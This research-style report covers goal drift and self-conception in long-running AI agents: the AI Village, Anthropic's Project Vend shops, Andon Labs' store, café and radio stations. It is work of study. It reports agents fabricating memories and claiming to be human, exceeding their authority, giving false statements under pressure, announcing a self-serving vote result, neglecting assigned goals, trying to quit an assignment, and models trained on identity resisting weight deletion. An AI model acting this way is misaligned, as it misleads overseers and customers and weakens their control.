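# Drift of Goals and Self-Conception in Long-Running AI Agent Experiments

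## How a long-running agent keeps its goal and its self-conception

A long-running AI agent is a language model that acts through tools in a loop for days, weeks or months, with some record that carries over from one session to the next. A language model by itself only takes in text, and often images, and produces text. An operator makes it an agent by wrapping it in software called a scaffold, which supplies instructions, turns the model's output into clicks or emails, feeds back the results and decides when the model runs. Since 2025, companies and research groups have put such agents in charge of small shops, in group chats with a dozen other models, and in simulated towns. Some kept to their task. Others did work nobody had asked for, took themselves to be human, or treated their surroundings as a test. Researchers discuss these cases under two headings, goal drift and self-conception.

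Most agents keep nothing from earlier tasks that could make their goals or self-conception drift. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) describes the usual arrangement as episodic, meaning the agent gets a task, works on it, returns a result and resets, so one task can't affect the next. The paper calls an agent "always-on" if stored state shapes its later actions, even if the program doesn't run continuously. An agent that stops every evening therefore counts if it starts the next morning from the previous day's notes.

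### Fixed weights, changing text

An agent usually drifts without any change to the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The weights stay the same while the agent runs because continual retraining is costly and complicated. In *Memento-Skills* (2026), the Memento-Team, a group that builds self-improving agents, concludes that if the weights don't change, every adaptation has to come in through the input.

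A little notation helps. Write S for the system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator places at the start of the text. Write M for the agent's own notes and R for recent events. Each action a is then a draw from a probability distribution:

a ~ p(a | S, M, R)

Here p is the model, and p never changes. (It is a draw because models choose somewhat at random among likely continuations, so two copies with identical text can still act differently.) Every so often the same model also writes itself new notes:

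M′ ~ p(M′ | S, M, R)

The first line means that any change to S, M or R can change what the agent does next. The second means that the new notes depend partly on the old ones, so a slant that enters the notes in week two can still influence the agent in week ten, long after the events that caused it have dropped out of R.

This matters mainly because R can't hold everything. A model can take into account only a limited amount of text at one time, its context window, and weeks of messages overflow it. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), in which a model ran a small office shop for about a month, included note-taking tools for that reason. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes internal memory, which is in the model's weights and running state, from external memory, which is stored outside the model as text or in a database. Persistent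 memory in long-running agents is mostly external, so people studying them can open the file and read what changed.

Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, tested whether notes affect a model's actions on unrelated tasks. They gave models memories that recorded a personal trait, such as impatience or cost-consciousness, then set them tasks to which the trait was irrelevant. All eight models chose worse settings for their tool calls. The rate of degraded settings was 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral memories. The team had repeatedly refined its 105 scenarios to bring out the effect, so these results are better evidence that notes can distort actions than of how often this happens in ordinary use.

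### One cycle in the AI Village

AI Digest, a research initiative that tracks what AI systems can do, has run the AI Village every weekday since 1 April 2025. Models from several companies share a group chat, and each has its own computer and internet access. The operators set them a new goal most weeks, such as organising a park clean-up or selling merchandise. The Village began with four agents running two hours a day. In 2026 Kozobarich, an outside observer, reported in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that it had 27 agents working eight hours a day.

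Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* describes the agent loop as of June 2026. Each turn starts with a prompt, which opens with basic information from the operators about the agent's situation, its tools and the current goal. The agent's memory follows, which is text the agent has written. The prompt ends with the latest events, including chat messages from the other agents and the agent's own recent actions and the thoughts that went with them. The model replies in a set format that picks one tool, such as a click at certain coordinates. The Village's server carries out the click, takes a screenshot and sends it back in a new prompt.

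After about 40 actions, the scaffold prompts the agent to turn its recent context into a note using the "consolidate" tool. A further prompt asks for everything the agent wants to remember. The scaffold adds the note to the end of the existing memory, and a new session begins in which the agent can no longer see whatever it left out. Another agent may mention the missing information, or an old project file may contain it. The agent can also use a search tool to ask about past days, but it has to realise that something is missing before it will search.

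Memory grows like this until it passes a maximum length, and then the agent is asked to rewrite all of it in a shorter form. The operators encourage agents to keep as much as they can, and the scaffold rejects a rewrite that is too short. AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026), about a day the agents spent on their own note-keeping, describes a test by one of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, that hit a minimum of 7,500 characters. Rewriting carries different risks from appending because it runs all the older entries through the model again and removes their original wording from the prompt, whereas appending leaves them unchanged.

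The rewrite is uncommon, but the cycle as a whole repeats very often. AI Digest's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* page listed 197,111 computer actions in 178 days. At one consolidation per 40 actions, the agent would have written itself nearly 5,000 notes.

Memory also survives a change of goal. When the operators ended a week of running YouTube channels in May 2026, they told the agents that they could write in their memory that the goal was done, and left the note-keeping to them. So the text behind an agent's next action has several writers, and they work at different speeds:

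| What shapes the next action | Who writes it | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The developer, in training | Only if the operator swaps the model |
| System prompt: situation, tools, current goal | The operator | Usually each week, with the goal |
| Memory | The agent, within length limits that the operator sets | About every 40 actions |
| Recent events | Other agents, websites, humans, the agent itself | At every step |

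The goal is partly protected from drift because every prompt repeats it in the operator's words, however loosely the agent has paraphrased it in its notes. The agent's self-conception is less protected because, although the prompt tells the agent who and where it is, the agent relies mainly on its notes for what it has been through and what it is supposed to be good at.

Restoring an agent's original self-description doesn't necessarily undo the changes stored in its memory. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, changed an agent's self-description from careful to quick and decisive, let it collect memories under the new description, and then put the old one back. A second model scored how decisive the agent's answers were. The score was 2.0 with the careful description, 7.0 after the edit, and 5.4 after the old description was restored, so roughly two-thirds of the shift survived in memory.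 The test covered only five tasks and one model family. The memories also recorded that users liked speed and confidence, so some of the effect may be deference to what users had asked for.

Agents can also fail to follow their own notes. Claude Opus 4.7, another Village agent, had a rule in its memory about checking for messages it had already sent, but sent duplicate feedback anyway. Its own explanation was that "rules in memory don't run themselves". Text in the context window makes some behaviour more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

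### Assigned, pursued and stated goals

An agent's "goal" can mean what the operator asked for (the assigned goal), what the agent's actions serve (the pursued goal) or what the agent says it is doing (the stated goal). These differed in Project Vend. The system prompt instructed the shopkeeper agent to make a profit. After an employee questioned its discounts, the agent announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. Anthropic suspects that training as a helpful assistant had made the model too willing to give people what they asked for. If so, the pursued goal was something like keeping customers happy.

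The goal an agent is pursuing can't be observed directly, and an agent that is merely bad at making money may look much like one that is pursuing a different goal. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by simulating an investment fund in which the stocks that serve the assigned goal never overlap with those that serve a rival goal, and counting purchases. This measure does not rely on the models' own accounts of their motives, which may be unfaithful. The paper defines goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time. For agents that run for months, it is more useful to define goal drift slightly more strictly, as a lasting movement of the pursued goal away from the assigned one.

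Drift has to last, which rules out many errors. An agent running a shop that quotes a price below cost once has made a mistake, but if it does so week after week and describes this in its notes as good service, that begins to look like drift. The border isn't sharp, because a single error when an agent consolidates its memory can have permanent effects. Binksmith mentions that an agent will sometimes forget it has a Twitter account and never tweet again, though few people would say that its goal had changed.

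Temporary lapses differ from lasting drift. Over two days in 2025, the Vend shopkeeper claimed to be a person, and then it stopped. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into its measurements. Arike and colleagues had scored cumulative purchases, so an early lapse still counted after the agent recovered. Menon and colleagues instead score how the agent's money is allocated at each step. Once the agent has invested its whole budget, the score is the share in the wrong stocks, so an agent that strays and comes back returns to zero. In the field, the nearest equivalent is to check the agent's notes some time later. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* does this for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had been logging "proof" of a hostile adversary in its computer. Other agents persuaded it otherwise in nine minutes, and the correction was still in its memory a week later.

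*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes semantic drift, in which repeated summarising makes an agent's notes less accurate, from goal drift, in which biases accumulated in memory lead the agent to depart from its instructions. An agent with inaccurate notes may still be pursuing the goal its operator set, but doing so badly.

When an operator replaces an agent's model with a newer one, the weights change while the notes may stay, the reverse of the ordinary situation. Behaviour can then shift overnight without any drift, which matters when reading year-long records. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports that o3, an OpenAI model, regularly left its assigned goals to work on spreadsheets and that the later GPT-5.2 did not. This is a difference between two models, not a change within one agent. However, text left by an older model can still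 influence a newer one. Menon and colleagues let newer models take over a trading run from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had drifted over 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had held to the goal when they started fresh, mostly carried on in the drifted direction.

### What an agent takes itself to be

An agent's self-conception is what it says it is and what it acts as if it were. The term implies nothing about consciousness. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) also sets consciousness aside and gives a formal definition with two parts: which object, process or collection the model identifies as itself, and whether it judges that this thing persists through a given change. For a language model, "I" might mean the weights, the running process, the model family, the goal or a set of preferences. If it means the weights, the agent ends when the weight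 file is deleted, but if it means the goal, the agent persists as long as something still pursues that goal.

A model's self-description can affect its behaviour. Hao and Ho trained five open models on plain statements of identity that contained no preferences or intentions. Models that had learned "I am my weights" then rejected a proposal to delete those weights 45 percentage points more often than before. For models that identified with their goal, the corresponding rise was only 8 points. These changes came from retraining the weights, so they don't show that an agent's notes could have the same effect.

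Field reports mostly concern simpler problems. Some agents have been unclear on whether they are human; Tekofsky recalls early Village agents planning events that they would attend in person. Others have slid into a role. Gemini 2.5 Pro appointed itself coordinator of a joint project, and Kozobarich and Horwitz, in *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, named it the "Bug Czar" for its long campaign of reporting faults, most of which were its own misclicks. Some agents doubt that their surroundings are real. On New Year's Eve 2025, Gemini 3 Pro gave the date in its reasoning and added "in this simulation". Roles can also affect goals, because an agent that has settled into finding bugs will probably spend its day doing that, whatever the operator asked for.

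### Kinds of study

The evidence comes from deployments, simulations and controlled tests. Deployments such as Project Vend and the Village put agents among real people and websites. They can show that something happens, but not how often or why. Tekofsky notes that the Village runs only one copy of each model, with its own context and memory, so nobody can tell whether a habit comes from the model or from that copy's notes. Simulations of a shop or a town are less realistic, but they let researchers run the same weeks many times and compare models. Controlled tests change one thing, such as a rival goal or a line of memory, and keep everything else the same, so they are the best way to find causes. But they tend to be short. The trading runs in Menon and colleagues' experiments lasted a few dozen steps, about as many as a Village agent takes between two consolidations.

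## Shops run by AI agents: Project Vend and its successors

A shop is a convenient test of whether an agent keeps to its goal, since the operator can state the goal in one sentence and check the bank balance every evening. The fullest record comes from Project Vend, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began in 2025 with Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that evaluates AI systems. Andon Labs had already built Vending-Bench, a simulated vending machine business run by models, and the two companies wanted to see how its results carried over to a real fridge with real customers. The idea spread quickly, and Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counts seven machines in the offices of AI companies and firms close to the industry. Agents made all the business decisions there, and Andon Labs' staff helped with ordering and restocking for a fee when an agent asked.

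Anthropic sells the model that ran the shop, so it has an interest in showing that models can work for weeks with little or no help, and Andon Labs benefits from the attention. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026), a report for the local news site SFist, describes one of Andon Labs' later projects as a store with no clear purpose except to market the startup. The operators also chose which episodes to publish, and strange episodes make better stories than uneventful ones, so their reports are a poor basis for estimating how often anything happens. But much of what they published is embarrassing to them, which makes it easier to believe.

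### The first month

The shop was a small refrigerator in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with some baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. A single instance of Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran it for about a month in the spring of 2025. According to the system prompt Anthropic published, the model owned a vending machine, had the task of making a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The prompt included a name, an email address and a "home office" address for the model. It also included the words "You are a digital agent" and a note that humans at Andon Labs could restock or inspect the machine at an hourly rate.

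Claudius could search the web, change prices, and talk to customers on Slack, the chat service that Anthropic's staff use. It kept notes on things like its current balance and projected cash flow. Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling Claudius, and the email tool couldn't send real emails. The instructions had also led Claudius to believe that it was talking to people by email when it was on Slack.

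The shop lost money. Its worst drop in value came from tungsten cubes, which one employee requested as a joke and others then wanted. Claudius quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost, bought many of them, and sold them for less than it had paid. It gave discount codes to people who pressed for them on Slack and let many others use those codes to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave away some items, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube.

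The discounts bear most directly on the question of goals. An employee asked Claudius why the shop offered Anthropic staff 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and planned to end the discounts, but the plan was short-lived. It is unclear from Anthropic's account whether the plan never reached Claudius's notes in a form the model would act on, or whether it did and the next friendly request outweighed it. The account does list learning and memory among the substantial problems of this phase.

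Anthropic suspects that eagerness to please contributed to the losses, but it can't explain all of them. A customer offered Claudius $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online in the United States. Selling it would have pleased the customer and earned the shop $85, but Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to pay into a Venmo account it had made up. It also kept charging $3 for a Coke Zero beside a staff fridge that held the same drink for free, even after a customer pointed this out. These were shopkeeping mistakes that served no rival goal, and they happened in the same month as the generosity. The generosity may not be drift in the strict sense either, because drift is a change from a starting point and Anthropic's account describes no early period in which Claudius protected its margins.

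### 31 March to 1 April 2025

On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, who did not exist. When an Andon Labs employee pointed this out, Claudius sent an irritated reply and threatened to look for other restocking services. The exchange continued overnight, and Claudius claimed to have gone in person to 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home address of the cartoon family the Simpsons, to sign its original contract with Andon Labs. From then on it wrote as if it were human.

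The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes or carry anything. Claudius responded by trying to send a large number of emails to Anthropic's security team. (Given the limits of its email tool, presumably none arrived.)

Claudius eventually noticed that the date was 1 April. Its internal notes then described a meeting with Anthropic security in which it was told that it had been modified to believe it was a real person as an April Fool's joke. No such meeting had taken place, and nobody had played a joke. Claudius gave this explanation to the baffled staff, stopped claiming to be a person and went back to running the shop.

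Anthropic says that it does not understand what triggered the episode or how the agent recovered. It mentions that parts of the setup were somewhat deceptive, such as the confusion between Slack and email, but does not claim that this was the cause. It also rightly declines to predict from one example that AI-run businesses will be full of such crises. The episode does show that a capable model doing an ordinary task could lose track of the fact that it was software for the better part of a day.

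Claudius first made up a colleague named Sarah, and began making claims about itself only after an Andon Labs employee contradicted it. It brought up the contract signing to support its side of the argument. If the employee had not challenged it about Sarah, nothing more might have happened, but there is no way to test this.

The system prompt didn't prevent any of this. If the scaffold included the standing instructions at every step, as is usual, the statement that Claudius was a digital agent was still in its context when it described its tie. A long run of recent messages in a consistent voice can evidently outweigh a short phrase at the start of the context.

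Claudius recovered an accurate idea of what it was by inventing a memory of how it had lost it. Its behaviour on 2 April looked normal, but its notes recorded a meeting that never happened, which later sessions could have taken as fact. Anthropic reports no further trouble from that note. Still, the case shows that an agent's behaviour can recover while its records become less accurate, so checking one doesn't replace checking the other.

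### Seymour Cash

Anthropic reported on the second phase in December 2025. By then it had moved the shop to newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5, and added machines in New York and London and a second one in San Francisco. It hadn't trained any model specially for shopkeeping. Claudius now had a database of customers and orders, an inventory list that always showed what it had paid for each item, a web browser, a way to collect payment before it ordered, and a tool for setting itself reminders. Anthropic still gave it no way to pay for anything on its own, so that it would always have to check with a human before a purchase.

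Anthropic also set up a second agent, Seymour Cash, as Claudius's chief executive. Seymour could set Claudius targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sale at a loss, and Claudius had to report back in a Slack channel the two agents shared. Anthropic wanted to put pressure on Claudius to perform and to stop the indiscriminate discounts of the first phase.

Under Seymour, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. In stern messages, Seymour set a minimum margin of 50%, required its approval for every financial decision, and told Claudius to "Build the empire." But it approved Claudius's requests to go easy on customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It refused more than a hundred, which implies more than eight hundred approvals. Seymour also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop an item's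 full price, while a discount costs only part of it. Anthropic concludes that the business may have started making money despite its chief executive.

Seymour stated a strict goal but pursued nearly the same one as Claudius. Anthropic thinks this is unsurprising, because both agents ran on the same model and shared its blind spots. As manager, Seymour changed only the form of the agents' generosity, so anyone who tracked discounts alone, which had looked bad in the first phase, would have concluded that the agents had returned to the assigned goal.

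Anthropic's staff sometimes came in to find that Seymour and Claudius had been chatting until morning and had ended up discussing "eternal transcendence". In the exchange that Anthropic published, after 12 hours and 47 minutes, Seymour announces an ultimate final achievement and Claudius confirms it, both writing largely in capitals. The messages give revenue of $527 but attach to it an "infinite pipeline" across four continents, so the agents kept using the vocabulary of their assigned goal after it had stopped referring to anything. Claudius also listed 27 notes "chronicling" the journey. If those notes existed, they could have carried the mood of the night into the next day.

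This probably happened at night because no customers were writing in, though this is a guess. The newest text in front of each agent would have been the other agent's last message, and both agents were inclined to agree. Anthropic points to a similar pattern it had seen when two copies of a Claude model talked to each other without a task. In the shop, it happened to agents that had a business to run and targets to meet. More forceful prompting eventually stopped it, which points more to a habit that instructions could override than to a lasting change in the agents' goals.

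### An election by mistake

Claudius could also lose track of who was in charge. Anthropic's staff voted on a name for the new chief executive, later called Seymour. An employee called Mihir proposed "Big Dawg", and a colleague convinced Claudius, without evidence, that their entire part of the organisation had voted for it. The same colleague then suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", and Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected as the actual chief executive. The humans overseeing the project had to give the post back to Seymour.

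The staff were plainly enjoying themselves, but the episode matters here because an agent's assigned goal depends on whom it accepts instructions from. A customer who can become the boss through a naming contest could, in principle, also assign it a new goal. Customers changed Claudius's behavior in smaller ways too, and some persuaded it to end all its messages with a particular emoji or sign-off.

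In other cases the agents went beyond their authority until a bystander stepped in. After an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius offered that employee a job as security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. When a colleague told it that it had no power to hire, it answered that the chief executive would have had to approve the hire anyway. Claudius and Seymour were also ready to agree a price in advance for a large load of onions until another member of staff told them that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. Anthropic writes that its agents still needed a great deal of human support, both for carrying boxes and for getting out of situations like these, but it gives no count of the interventions. Those it describes mostly came from customers who happened to notice something, and a shop with less watchful customers would have had fewer.

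### What steadied the shop

Loss-making weeks had largely disappeared by the end of the second phase. Anthropic says one of its most effective changes was requiring Claudius to follow a procedure. When someone asked for a new product, Claudius had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering. Previously, it had just quoted a low price and an optimistic date. The new quotes had higher prices and longer waits, but were more realistic. Anthropic commented that it had rediscovered bureaucracy, and that checklists work as a kind of institutional memory.

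This is consistent with an agent whose weights stay fixed while the text it works from changes. In the first phase, Claudius had to remember what a cube had cost or think to look it up. In the second, the software recorded the cost and displayed it every time. The procedure was likewise in instructions that the agent did not write and could not lose by paraphrasing. Both changes moved something that mattered to the goal out of the agent's own notes.

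This is only an interpretation, because other things changed in the same months. The models were newer, and Anthropic improved the prompts, which helped with the discounts. It also added a third agent, Clothius, to handle custom T-shirts and other merchandise, and believes that the clear division of work helped. Customers got bored after months of pestering Claudius for deals and largely moved on to other tricks. Anthropic says there was no clean line between the two phases and that it kept adjusting the setup throughout. Its account of the second phase mentions no repeat of the blazer episode, but nobody can say which change, if any, prevented one.

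The improvement held for customers dealing in good faith. To test it against others, Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters take over Claudius in their newsroom and try both the old setup and the new one. They found inventive ways to get things for free. The agent "was quickly manipulated", according to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026). This finding is about pressure more than time, because an agent that gives in when pushed will do so on its first day, before weeks of notes have piled up.

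### Luna at Andon Market

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop in Cow Hollow, a neighbourhood of San Francisco. It took a three-year lease and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna's instruction was to open a store and make a profit. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set prices and opening hours, and hired the staff, whom it supervises through security cameras, email and a phone line. Andon Labs legally employs the workers and guarantees their pay. Fortune (2026) quotes the company's assurance that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone, followed by the words "For now."

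Thirteen days after the opening, Luna published a blog post replying to sceptics on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. *On Running a Real Business* is a rare example of a long-running agent describing its own job. Luna wrote that it made dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input, and that it turned to "the Board" when a tool broke or a strategic question came up. It listed a body among the things it lacked. On this point Luna was steadier than Claudius, though a short public post isn't comparable to a long night of argument.

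The post is less reliable about Luna's independence. When a commenter asked for logs separating human decisions from the AI's, Luna replied with examples, such as orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards that no human had approved beforehand. It wrote that if the store failed, the failure would be its own, and that no team of engineers was "pulling levers behind a curtain". It also said that it could technically fire people and that it was learning by doing. Any such learning depended on its notes, which soon turned out to have a large gap.

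The post also shows that the stated goal had changed within two weeks. Andon Labs had asked for a profitable shop. Luna wrote that the real experiment was whether AI could "build something that matters to a neighborhood", and described wanting a useful and beautiful place where visitors might come away feeling more grounded. Human shopkeepers talk like this too, and Luna also raised concerns about revenue once the novelty wears off, so one piece of public relations is not enough to call this drift. By August, Stan notes, the shop had made sales but no profit.

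Luna's candor about itself did not always make its statements more useful. In a telephone interview with NBC, it explained why it stocked a certain brand of tea and how well the brand suited the store, although the shop sells no tea. Moneywise reports that Luna emailed within minutes of the call to correct this, adding "I don't know why I said that" and admitting that it tended to make up plausible details under conversational pressure. That description of the fault is fair, but Luna gave it only after the interview, when it had a chance to compare its answer with its records.

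### The missing handbook

The best evidence about Luna's memory comes from a dismissal. Luna wrote an employee handbook six days before hiring, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarised press coverage of the case. Under its rules, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness after that could lead to dismissal. One employee then arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts and once, while working alone, opened the shop 68 minutes late. Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals.

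Andon Labs says the handbook had "disappeared" from Luna's memory. A search later found it, so it had only dropped out of the text Luna saw day to day, and nothing in that text prompted Luna to look for it. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), a reprint of a story from the business magazine Inc., reports that this lasted weeks, while Barmann reports months. In The Star's version, Luna routinely forgave the lateness, whereas Stan describes months of escalating warnings and extra training without consequences. Both may be accurate, since a manager can warn someone many times and never act on it.

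Andon Labs then stepped in and told Luna to do "a deep memory search" for the guidelines, and afterwards to consider whether the employee was really the right fit. Luna found its rules and proposed a warning, which Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* describes as formal and TechFeed as only verbal. Luna went through the whole history only after a researcher pointed out that the employee had already been through several formal conversations, including a written warning. It then recommended parting ways, with a final warning and a two-week improvement plan as the alternative. Humans at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Luna had thought it best to do this in a conversation, which in practice meant a human would do it.

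Luna had thus lost track of both the rule and how far it had already gone in applying it, and its operators had to remind it of each in turn. The wording of their reminders favoured one answer, and Barmann thought the humans had more or less led Luna to its decision. Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI* (2026) quotes Andon Labs' acknowledgement that Luna "needed a nudge from us". Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, said that a human boss would have fired the employee much sooner.

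Some evidence suggests that Luna was already inclined to be lenient, and that forgetting the handbook only removed an obstacle. In its April post, when the handbook was new, Luna wrote that it would not fire anyone lightly and would work with a struggling employee first. An earlier Andon Labs report, which TechFeed also summarises, found that Luna and the agent running the company's Stockholm café had approved all 26 leave requests they received and issued no warnings over 27 unexcused late arrivals. A worker at the shop told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had, under "a damn near non-entity". This leniency towards staff looks like the same softness that Claudius showed with discounts.

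Andon Labs also replayed the case with seven models, three times each, which is the closest any of the shop projects came to an experiment. Four of the seven recommended dismissal every time, and one, GPT-5.6 Terra, never did. The more capable models chose dismissal more consistently. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model with a reputation for flattering its users, which Andon Labs tested separately, chose it in 20% of runs. Since the replays gave different models the same text, they show that the decision depends partly on the model. They can't show how four months of accumulated notes affected Luna, because every model started from a situation that somebody had already prepared.

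Hiring a replacement went the same way. Luna recommended a candidate with several warning signs, including a missed interview, and so did all 21 replays. When reminded of the trouble with the previous employee, 18 of the 21 replays decided to check references first. Luna could not reach any of the referees, but gave the candidate a paid trial shift anyway and again recommended hiring. Andon Labs then made one successful reference check a condition of hiring, and the candidate didn't get the job. Although the dismissal was only weeks old, its lesson influenced the next decision only after a human reminded the model of it.

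Sources disagree about which model ran the shop: Stan reports Claude Sonnet 4.6 and The Star reports Claude Opus 4.8. Both could be right if Andon Labs upgraded the agent, and in that case a change in Luna's conduct between April and August would not necessarily be drift. Luna was still the manager when a KQED producer interviewed it and its staff for *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026), published around the start of December. That makes it one of the longest-running agents with human employees. Its operators have rescued its memory at least once.

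### The Stockholm café

In mid-April 2026, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm with human baristas managed by an agent called Mona. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reports that Mona runs on Google's Gemini, which makes the café a useful comparison with the Claude-based shops. Mona seems to have similar memory problems. One barista told the news agency AFP that Mona forgets his holiday requests, messages him throughout the night, and regularly asks him to pay for supplies out of his own pocket. If this is typical, an agent that approves every leave request is less generous than it appears, because an approval does little for the worker once the agent has forgotten it.

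The same kind of forgetting under a different model might suggest that the scaffold is at fault. It is hard to draw a firmer conclusion, because Andon Labs built both setups and one barista's complaint is weak evidence for a comparison.

Other mistakes at the café have more to do with what Mona knew about its surroundings. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Andon Labs' account of the first week. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, it suggested the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Because fresh tomatoes were spoiling, it bought 22.5 kg of tinned ones for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The baristas began displaying the oddest purchases on a shelf that customers could see, which they called the "Hall of Shame". Mona was still trying to stock the café but understood it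 poorly, so these mistakes are not goal drift.

Mona had less human oversight than an agent running an office fridge, but it always had some. According to *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*, an AFP story carried by Nova News, Andon Labs was content with the salary Mona offered and would have stepped in otherwise.

### Four radio stations

Agents ran on their own for longest in the radio project, which also produced the clearest case of an agent objecting to its assignment. Andon Labs set up four stations, each run by a different model: Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Each agent started with the same prompt and $20, had full control over songs, programmes, money and replies to listeners, and had to find its own sponsors. The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months* reports that the agents developed four entirely different personalities.

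The SWLing Post (2026), a blog for radio enthusiasts, relays a Business Insider story that Claude tried to quit running a radio station because it had decided that broadcasting around the clock was unethical. In most of the other cases in this section, the agent kept professing its assigned goal while doing something else. Here the agent abandoned the stated goal and gave a reason. The objection seems strange, since a station that never closes harms no one in particular and software doesn't need sleep. The model may have been applying to itself a concern about working hours that belongs to human staff. That would make this a matter of self-conception too, but nothing in the reports confirms it.

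The resignation did not last. In Andon Labs' *We let four AIs run radio stations. Here's what happened* (13 May 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 is running a station called Thinking Frequencies. An agent that depends on a scaffold can announce that it is leaving, but its operator decides whether to keep prompting it.

The differences between the stations may reflect the characters of the four models, and the shared prompt supports this. But each model had only one station, so the same doubt applies as in the AI Village, and a second Claude station might have turned out quite unlike the first. At $20 each, a few more stations per model would not have cost much in seed money.

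In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google think up their own businesses and compete for real profit. The fifteen web shops it lists, including Santa Picked Up and Same Day Funeral Programs, made 12 sales between them, and all lost money. These results concern commerce and so far provide little evidence about goals or memory.

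## The AI Village: goals and self-conceptions over more than a year

In AI Digest's AI Village, the operators change the goal every week or few weeks while the agents keep their notes. An agent that runs a shop, by contrast, has one goal for as long as the shop stays open. The Village is therefore useful for studying what agents carry from one task into the next, but poorly suited to measuring how long an agent can stay on one task.

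### From four agents to 27

The Village has grown in both agents and running time since it opened. Tekofsky, Binksmith and Kozobarich give its size at successive dates:

| Period | Agents | Hours per weekday |
|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | 4 | 2 |
| July to September 2025 | 7 | 3 |
| October to December 2025 | 10 or 11 | 4 to 5 |
| June 2026 | more than 15 | 4 |
| Later in 2026 | 27 | 8 |

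AI Digest adds new models from the leading companies as they come out and rarely removes old ones, so models of very different ability work side by side. Gemini 2.5 Pro joined in April 2025 and has been active for more than 2,000 hours, according to AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* page. By mid-2026 the operators usually split the chat into two rooms, one for the most capable model from each leading company and one for the other models.

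Between April and December 2025 the operators set 16 goals, each lasting 20 to 80 hours of running time. These included raising money for charity, holding a live event, competing at selling merchandise, debating, running an experiment on human volunteers, reducing global poverty and playing chess. In 2026 some agents also received individual goals that ran for weeks alongside the shared ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro's goal was to gain followers on a site called delve.town.

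At first, human viewers could type into the group chat, where they helped the agents when they got stuck, sent them on random quests and sometimes trolled them. AI Digest then closed the chat to outsiders. Binksmith dates the open period from April to August 2025, but Tekofsky says it ended midway through the merchandise contest, which finished in mid-July. Since then, the agents have mostly prompted one another, apart from the operators' messages and the occasional email.

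### What became of the assigned goals

OpenAI's o3, which joined in April 2025, is the Village's clearest case of an agent not doing what it was asked to do. *The Persona-lities of the AI Village* (Tekofsky, 2025) describes it ignoring the Village's goals for weeks to fill 856 rows of a master spreadsheet. When the agents had to design a benchmark and test themselves on it, o3 took charge of the tracking document and logged the others' progress instead of doing the tests. AI Digest's timeline of the Village records that o3 searched its browser history for a spreadsheet during a week of competitive gaming.

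o3 was also quick to claim authority. Tekofsky, in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* (2025), recounts how viewers asked the agents to hold a public vote on who should lead the live event. o3 announced a result in its own favour without checking. Claude Sonnet 3.7 then looked at the votes and found that 9 of the 13 were against o3. An agent that takes itself to be the coordinator has a ready reason to keep the records rather than do the work, so the spreadsheets may have followed from the role.

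o3's spreadsheet work lasted for months, so it is a better candidate for goal drift than anything in the shops. But o3 left one new goal after another for the same kind of work, rather than gradually moving away from a goal it had been pursuing. This suggests it already had the disposition when it joined the Village. GPT-5, from the same developer, started its first Village goal by creating a spreadsheet, before it could have picked up the habit from its notes. The operators later named GPT-5 alongside o3 as notorious for neglecting goals, though they published much less detail about GPT-5.

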